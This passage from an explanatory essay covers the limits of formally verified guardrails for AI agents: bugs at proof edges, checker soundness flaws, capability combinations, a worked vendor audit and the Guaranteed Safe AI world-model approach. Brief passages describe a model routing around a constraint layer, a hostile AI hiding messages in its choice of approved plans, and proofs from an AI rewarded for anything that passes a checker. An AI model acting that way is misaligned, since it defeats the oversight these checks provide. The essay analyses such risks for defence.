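The model and the real effect can differ in something as simple as a unit. Suppose the layer reads amounts in cents and limits them to 50,000, while the refund tool reads the same number in dollars. An approved request for 50,000 then pays $50,000 instead of $500. The error would appear in payment records as a factor of 100, but differential testing of the model against a test copy of the payment system can find it earlier.

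This premise matters much more for agents that run shell commands. Sistla and colleagues call Tether's mapping from observed effects to modelled actions a "semantic contract". They state that their guarantees hold only if the mapping is right, so they fuzzed it.

Facts can be wrong because they are out of date. Suppose the layer copies the order records every hour. At 10:05 a shop assistant refunds $400 on an order, and at 10:20 the agent asks to refund $300 on the same order. The layer's copy still shows no refunds, so the layer approves the request and the refunds total $700.

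A log of verdicts wouldn't reveal this, because an auditor needs to compare the total the layer read with the true total at that moment. An Oracle article on checking agents' plans against company policy describes a design that can record the policy version, the facts, the approval status and the time of each decision. To prevent the error, the layer can read the total from the payment records when it decides, and lock the order until the refund finishes.

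A tool can break its contract without any attack. If the connection drops just after the payment company pays, the refund tool may get an error and retry, so one approval produces two payments. The layer can give each approved refund a unique number, and the payment company can ignore any request that repeats a number. A runtime check can also read the order's total after each refund and stop the agent if the total doesn't match the contract.

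### What went wrong in three verified systems

Repeated requests also exposed a gap in a system with a machine-checked proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers.

| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
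|---|---|---|
| The protocols that the proofs cover | 0 | |
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | After a temporary error opening a file, a server behaved as if its saved data didn't exist |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that a program had passed when the solver had crashed |

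All 16 problems were at the edges of the proofs, in parts that are typically only a few hundred lines long. The study may understate problems elsewhere because it focused on source code and specifications and left out the operating system and hardware.

IronFleet's code ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that the omission was a bug. They had known about it, and their definition of correctness didn't include handling each request exactly once. Both positions are reasonable, but a retailer that relied on the word "verified" could have paid customers twice.

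The zero in the table is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, because the team spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. They also reviewed one year of bug reports for four mature unverified systems and counted 12 bugs in the corresponding protocols, at least one in each system. But those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

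The team then built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It duplicates and reorders network messages, makes disk operations fail, deliberately breaks the verified code to see whether the proof then fails, and checks that the verifier rejects what it should. The researchers already knew about the bugs when they built the toolkit, so this result doesn't predict how many unknown bugs it would find. But the same tests would suit a constraint layer, and they take little work compared with a proof.

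A more recent case has a similar pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved in Lean that for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing with Claude's help. In 105 million runs, the fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on, and a crash in the code that opens archives. Nobody had proved anything about that code. The formula above wouldn't have helped, because it covers only files the library itself compressed.

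*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified encryption libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code, and one of them was a wrong constant.

Libcrux's makers give a more favourable account. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The current version of Kobeissi's list is later, from June. The two agree that most bugs turn up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code. Bhargavan adds that people have twice found a wrong specification in HACL*, an older library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux, in its nine years of use.

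### The running code and the proof checker

A company can prove one version of its code and deploy another. Reproducible builds help detect this. Anyone who compiles the same source should get an identical file, byte for byte, and can compare it with the program on the server. This connects the running program to the source. To connect the source to the proof, the build has to run the proof on exactly that source and stop if the proof fails.

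Some build systems don't check proofs by default. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), reports that false proofs in Cryspen's encryption libraries went undetected for this reason. The company also found axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof, that made everything built on them unreliable. An auditor can catch both problems by running the proofs on a fresh machine and listing every axiom they use.

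Compiled code can also differ from the definition that the theorem is about. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function in Lean whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers on an extreme input. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the Lean team fixed the function within five days. Lean lists an extra axiom for proofs that rely on running compiled code, so the trick is easy to spot in a proof. A mismatch like this would be harder to spot in a monitor compiled from proved definitions, because the theorem would be true and the program would still misbehave.

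The checker can be wrong. In July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any statement past the official checker. The bug was demonstrated with a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which also passed an independent checker called Nanoda. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, took this as evidence that a second checker wasn't enough in this case. According to Lean, Nanoda had a different bug, which the false proof also exploited.

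A second checker makes a false proof harder to construct if it is up to date. An honest team is unlikely to trigger a soundness bug by accident, but the risk is greater when proofs come from an AI rewarded for any proof that passes. Brossard advises organisations with security-critical proofs to check them again on the patched version. Lean has since fixed further soundness bugs, some of which could let a false proof through unless the team also used an external checker such as Nanoda.

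### How seL4 states its assumptions

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their theorems take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these items:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct. Most of this code handles entry to and exit from the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
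- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards do, don't overwrite the kernel.
- The model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The developers acknowledge that the last item is false. The model leaves out timing, for example, so a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. The separate proof that programs can't change data without permission doesn't depend on this assumption.

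For some processors, the compiler isn't on the list because automatic tools prove that the compiled program matches the verified C code. The developers think a list like this lets people decide whether to trust a system by checking a few small, specific pieces instead of reviewing many thousands of lines. They also expect these assumptions to cause far more trouble than the proof checker.

A theorem may hold on one machine and not on another. Not every property of seL4 is proved for every platform and configuration, and the project keeps a list of the configurations that have proofs. A company that runs its constraint layer on seL4 would need to check that its configuration is on that list.

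### How permitted steps combine into harm

Even if every other premise holds, the policy may permit $X$. Each rule can look reasonable alone while the permitted steps add up to something nobody wanted. (If $X$ is an injury or a power cut, excluding it also takes a model of how actions cause such harm.)

An agent might have permission both to read salaries and to publish web pages. Within one run, labels like Tether's can stop it from publishing after it has read salaries. But many agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose an agent reads confidential sales figures on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday a new session starts with every label at Public, and the agent puts the summary in a public post. Both sessions followed the rules, and an auditor would see the leak only by reading the two logs together. The remedy is to store the label with the note.

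Limits combine badly too. If three agents each keep their own count and may each refund up to $500 per order, they can together pay $1,500. They can share one counter, or they can have separate limits $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ that satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \le 500$$

Separate limits need no communication between the agents, but an agent with a limit of $166 can't pay a $300 refund by itself.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of the problem. A system has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce new ones. The closure $\text{cl}(A)$ is everything reachable from the set $A$. Let $u_1$ be reading customer records, $u_2$ publishing a web page, and $f$ publishing customer records. If a rule produces $f$ from $u_1$ and $u_2$ together, then

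$$f \notin \text{cl}(\{u_1\}), \qquad f \notin \text{cl}(\{u_2\}), \qquad f \in \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\})$$

An example with just two agents is enough to prove the theorem. Each agent has one capability and is safe on its own, but the two are unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

The theorem is less useful than the check that follows from it. The check starts with everything that any of the communicating agents can do, then repeatedly applies every rule whose conditions are met until nothing new appears. It must end because the number of capabilities is finite. If $f$ is in the result, the company can take away a capability or keep the two agents from exchanging data.

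In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% had a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are usually harmless, like a booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents combine into something dangerous. It does suggest that checking capabilities one at a time would miss a common structure. Someone still has to write the rules for checking combinations, and the check can't find a combination that no rule describes.

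### What a change does to the proof

| Change | What still holds | What needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | The proof about the layer | Tests of isolation, and error rates for any learned filter or classifier |
| A new tool | Theorems about the old actions, if the new tool can't alter the same data | A proof case for each new action, the tool's contract, and the check for combinations |
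| An update to an existing tool | The theorem | Tests that the tool still meets its contract |
| A policy edit | Theorems about the engine that hold for every policy, like Cedar's | Solver queries and proofs about what the policy excludes |
| A change to the layer's code | Theorems about the policy | The proof about the code, or the tests that compare the code with its model |
| A new platform or proof checker | The mathematics, if the old checker was right | The assumptions about the platform, and a fresh run of every proof |

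The first row shows the main advantage of proving properties of the layer, since the proof already covers every action any model could propose. But a more capable model may find a route around the layer that the old model never tried, so the team should repeat the isolation tests.

New tools are the most likely to cause trouble. If a developer adds a tool inside the layer's interface, the proof has to cover the new kind of action, and a verifier like Dafny will report an error until it does. If the developer connects the tool outside the layer, the theorem about the layer stays true and no proof fails, but the agent can use the tool without any check.

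Bhargavan describes proofs as "living artifacts" that code changes can invalidate. Cryspen therefore runs verification on every proposed change and merges it only after the proofs pass again.

### Auditing a vendor's claim

Some published claims are stronger in the title than in the text. Wu and colleagues titled their paper *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, but its abstract describes "a conditional formal foundation under explicit system assumptions". Oracle is more careful and states that checking plans against a policy doesn't prove the model or the whole system correct.

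Corvane, a fictional vendor, advertises, "Our refund agent is formally verified, so it can never issue an unauthorised refund." A retailer's auditor asks the following questions.

1. What exactly is the theorem? Corvane shows that for every request $q$,

   $$\text{approve}(q) \Rightarrow \text{amount}(q) \le 500 \,\lor\, \text{supervisor}(q)$$

   This is a statement about decisions on single requests. It doesn't mention the language model, so "agent" is already too broad.

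2. What does the theorem describe? It describes a model of the decision function, written in Lean. Customers use a separate program in the language Go, and Corvane compares the two on two million random requests every night. They have agreed since March. The evidence about the product is therefore a proof about the model plus a lot of testing.

3. Does the proof pass today? Corvane last ran it 11 weeks ago. The auditor runs it on the current rules and it fails, because somebody has since added a rule for damaged goods without a limit. Corvane adds the limit. The proof then passes on a patched version of Lean and on an independent checker, with no unproved axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The failure was at least reassuring in one respect, since it showed that the theorem isn't empty like the one about PocketFlow's documents.

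4. Can the agent pay anyone without going through the layer? It can. Goodwill credits use an older tool that calls the billing system directly, and nobody had counted them as refunds.

5. Where do the facts come from? The layer sends the payment itself, so the amount it checks is the amount it requests. The supervisor field is weaker. It becomes true when a supervisor approves any refund in a session and stays true until the session ends, so one approval covers every later refund.

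6. Can permitted refunds add up to a forbidden total? They can, because the policy has no running total. Ten refunds of $100 on one order would all go through.

7. Does the payment tool pay once? In a test environment, the auditor repeats requests and cuts connections at awkward moments. Each approved refund goes out once in 10,000 trials. That is test evidence, and it could change with the tool's next update.

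8. Is this the program that customers run? The auditor builds it from source and compares the result with Corvane's three servers. Two match. The third is still running the release with the faulty rule for damaged goods, and Corvane replaces it.

9. What happens after the next change? Until now, nothing would have happened. Corvane agrees to run the proof on every build and to block any release that fails.

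Corvane can then honestly make this claim:

For release 4.2, a machine-checked proof shows that our model of the refund policy approves a refund above $500 only if a supervisor has approved a refund in the same session. Nightly tests have found no difference between that model and the running program. The proof doesn't cover goodwill credits, the total paid on an order, or whether a customer deserves a refund. The result also depends on our login system, the payment service, Linux, and the Go and Lean software working correctly.

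This is much less than Corvane advertised, though still more than most vendors could show. Corvane could improve it most by routing goodwill credits through the layer, tying each approval to one refund, and keeping a total for each order. A longer proof would be worth paying for only after those changes.

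## Extending guarantees from actions to harm in the world

When an agent overpays a refund, the action and the harm are almost the same thing, so limiting the action also limits the harm. Usually the link is less direct. Suppose an agent runs a small island's electricity supply, and its constraint layer lets it switch a backup generator on and off. Whether switching the generator off at 3 p.m. causes a blackout depends on the wind, the demand and the state of other equipment, and the command includes no information about these. A proof that the agent sends only permitted commands therefore rules out a blackout only if somebody knows which commands cause one.

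### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes making knowledge of the world part of the proof, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The AI's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

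In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. This is useful when nobody can give exact probabilities. The island's model could give a range of 20 to 30 megawatts for demand without assigning a probability to each value, and the verifier would have to check every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way.

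They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and probability that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
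| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 8: a search whose coverage is known after a finite time | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A verifier at level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and strong guarantees need level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by using a stricter model for its sensors than for the people around it.

A guarantee can get a high grade without ruling out much harm. The proof that a layer never approves a refund above $500 arguably gets the top grade for its world model because it holds whatever happens outside the layer, but it guarantees nothing about what happens there.

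### Bounding the chance of a blackout

Suppose the island's world model contains two probability bounds that hold whatever happened earlier. In any hour, the wind drops suddenly with probability at most 1%. If the generator is running when this happens, it fails to cover the shortfall with probability at most 2%. If the generator is off, a sudden drop causes a blackout. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of a blackout in the next 24 hours.

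The agent first proposes to run the generator all day. The chance of a blackout in any hour is then at most $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, so

$$P(\text{blackout}) \le 1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{24} \approx 0.48\%$$

and the verifier approves. To save fuel, the agent then proposes switching the generator off for one hour:

$$P(\text{blackout}) \le 1 - 0.99 \times (1 - 0.0002)^{23} \approx 1.45\%$$

The verifier rejects this plan. Both calculations require only an upper bound on the probability of a drop in the wind, not the exact probability.

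That limit could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, it stays right for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Let $\delta$ be the verifier's bound. Every blackout happens either while the model is still right or after it has gone wrong, so

$$P(\text{blackout}) \le \delta + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

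With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ per hour, the bound for the first plan rises from 0.48% to 2.85%, nearly three times the limit. The bound stays within the limit only if the model is wrong at most about once in 4,600 hours, or six months. The verifier can't establish that error rate. By the formula for trials without a failure, the operators would need about 13,800 hours of correct predictions, or 19 months, for 95% confidence, and even that assumes errors in different hours are independent.

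They often aren't. Suppose the storms that force the wind turbines to shut down also damage the generator, so that it fails in 20% of these cases instead of 2%. The chance of a blackout during the day is then as high as 4.7%, almost ten times the verifier's figure, although every step of the proof is correct. A more cautious model could allow any failure rate up to 20%. Its bound would be true, but the verifier would reject even the plan that runs the generator all day, and the island would need a second generator.

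The problem gets worse over long periods. If the model may be wrong once in 4,600 hours, the formula guarantees only a 15% chance that it stays right for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Daily approval gives engineers regular chances to correct the model, but it doesn't make the system safe by itself, since a 1% risk each day allows an average of nearly four blackouts a year.

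They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a trustworthy backup system takes over, because nobody can simply switch off a power supply or the controller of a moving car.

### A guardrail that learns from outcomes

When nobody can write an adequate world model by hand, a guardrail can learn from simulated outcomes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) describes one such guardrail, ReGuard, built using ideas from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. ReGuard detects danger and proposes a safe alternative.

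The designers first define a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far state $s$ is from failure. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, and it becomes negative when the system fails. The safety value of a situation $z$ is

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions. This is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure is already unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A car ten metres from a wall at high speed has a positive margin but a negative value.

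If $V$ could be calculated exactly, the guardrail could let the agent act freely as long as the next situation had a positive value, and otherwise substitute the action that keeps the value highest. ReGuard only approximates $V$, using a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, that Pandya and colleagues trained by trial and error in simulators, so they have test results but no proof of safety.

In the driving simulation, the model reads a text description of the road and chooses whether to steer left, right or straight ahead.

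| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Control-theoretic filter that sees the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |

Training on outcomes helped a lot, but the car still failed on almost a fifth of its trips, which is far from safe. The monitor also recognised only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback couldn't recover.

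Pandya and colleagues also tested a filter that stops the simulation when it detects danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but cars using it reached the goal no more often than cars without a guardrail, and a real car can't stop instantly in front of an obstacle. Adding a separately trained recovery model barely helped, because the filter checked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late.

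In a shopping simulation, the guardrail could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with four or five for untrained Llama models. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

This approach still requires a world model, because training needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that no such simulator exists for many agent tasks.

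### ARIA's change of direction

The largest attempt described here to build guaranteed systems is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the goal of demonstrating such a system in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. AI would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, and full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds.

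In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

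ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. The original plan was to show that a verifier could serve as a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI, a safer alternative to open access through a chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this plan assumed that high-risk models might not become openly available, an assumption that proved wrong. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by the programme's new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

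The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. A separate team then attacks the result.

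Some work on the physical world continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world, and ARIA let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. Researchers on one of these projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

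Starting with software makes sense because AI has made it much easier to prove things about code, and a firewall's surroundings are simpler to describe than an island's weather. But it also postpones the programme's original plan to test whether anyone can guarantee an AI system's effects on the physical world.

### How good does the model have to be?

Critics doubt that such guarantees are coming soon. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs in the program, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

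Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that people spend the time listing possible threats directly.

Defenders of the approach agree that a guarantee is only as good as its model, but argue that the model can be imprecise as long as it is true. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. They add that every other safety method also relies on beliefs about the world, and that outsiders can at least examine those beliefs when they are written down in a model.

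The island example supports both sides. Someone would have had to think about storms to notice that the generator and the turbines could fail together, and the proof would not have helped. But a list of threats wouldn't have shown that switching the generator off for a single hour breaks a 1% limit.

The dispute is sharper for biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

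Even a perfect simulation would need data on the initial state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

Defenders reply that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a human body. One could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. Cautious rules usually block some useful things, and this one would block some gene therapies. The check is a much smaller problem than Dickson's, though still beyond current science. It also proves less, because it wouldn't cover Dickson's other example, in which somebody uses a gene-editing tool to insert DNA directly into human cells, without a virus.

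A model can account for uncertainty about initial conditions by allowing a range of starting states. The proof then requires only that the true state be within that range. However, the wider the range, the more harmless actions the verifier has to reject.

### Specifications, weights and hidden messages

Dickson argues that nobody can specify some requirements, such as that a chatbot never help to misinform. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and the developer can't know where an answer will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree that such requirements are hard to specify, and add that a simpler proxy may fail once a capable system optimises for it.

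Defenders answer that a specification can list the states a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without having to capture human values. AI can help by finding surprising cases that a draft allows, so that people can correct it. This answer works where engineers already know which states are dangerous.

Defenders expect AI assistants to draft world models that human experts then audit. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not much with modelling until superintelligence arrives, which would be too late. So far, there is much stronger evidence of rapid AI progress on proofs, where a checker can reject every mistake, than on world models. No such checker exists for a world model, and its errors may appear only when a prediction fails.

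Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a large model's weights are "completely intractable to reason about" matters less here. The verifier checks the AI's proposed output against the world model, so, like a constraint layer, it doesn't need a proof about the weights.

If the verifier would approve many different plans, a hostile AI could hide a message in its choice among them. Defenders suggest also requiring a proof that the approved answer is the only correct one. The AI could then convey at most one bit, by answering or refusing. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, so a weaker requirement would limit how much information the choice can carry.

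Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a DNA synthesiser is the machine its proof describes. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These help, but someone still has to inspect the hardware, just as someone has to check the software-level premises behind any constraint layer.

The defenders of "Guaranteed Safe AI" claim less than the name suggests. They want to contain a powerful AI and use its answers in fields that science understands well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones. They don't promise perfect safety, try to give an AI good goals, or consider the approach suitable for chatbots.

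This claim is reasonable, but it doesn't fit everything in the original proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues motivate their approach partly by arguing that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and their examples include an agent that gives medical advice and one that stabilises the climate. A guarantee for a power grid wouldn't cover a general-purpose agent that somebody else runs without a verifier.

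### A power grid and a person asking for advice

A power grid is close to the best case for the defenders. Engineers understand the physics, sensors measure the flow through major lines, and operators already work within limits on voltage and frequency. The total demand from a million households is fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle.

Even a loose bound could be valuable. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the UK's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable energy is available. The University of Oxford's *Sageflex Safeguarded AI Agents for Grid Edge Flexibility*, which describes a project to coordinate small energy devices, says a lack of safety guarantees has kept one promising kind of learned controller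 out of industrial use.

One design avoids the need to predict a whole year by keeping a cautious backup controller ready while the AI runs the grid. At each step, the verifier proves only that the backup could still return the grid to safety after the next couple of steps. If the verifier can't prove this, the backup takes over immediately. The guarantee then depends on a short forecast, the backup and the switch from the AI to the backup.

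Dickson's objections still apply to cases the model leaves out. If a million car chargers respond to the same price signal, they stop behaving like independent households, and the average is no longer a good guide. An attacker may also choose a combination of failures that the model treats as negligible. Engineers can widen the model to include such cases, but each addition leaves the AI less room to save money.

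Suppose someone asks an AI whether to stop taking a medicine. A model of the person that allows every possible reaction is certainly true, but it allows a dangerous reaction to any reply, including a refusal. The worst-case probability of harm is therefore 1 for every reply, so the verifier blocks them all.

Ammann's plan mentions specifications that compare the risk with what the risk would have been if the AI had done nothing. This comparison doesn't help here, because the same model also allows for the possibility that a person would have been fine without the reply and is harmed by it.

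The verifier can approve an action only under the assumption that people won't react in certain ways. Pandya and colleagues' third simulation shows how much can depend on such an assumption. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction, so ReGuard only had to phrase it persuasively. The driver reached the goal safely on 84.9% of trips when it had no particular personality, but on only 53.3% when it listened only to advice that sounded urgent.

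Only one trait changed between those two tests. Real people differ in many more ways, and a developer can't measure most of them before the system answers a question. The developer can still prove that every reply follows a narrower rule, such as the earlier one about doses. It would then take a clinical trial to find out whether patients who read the replies stay well.
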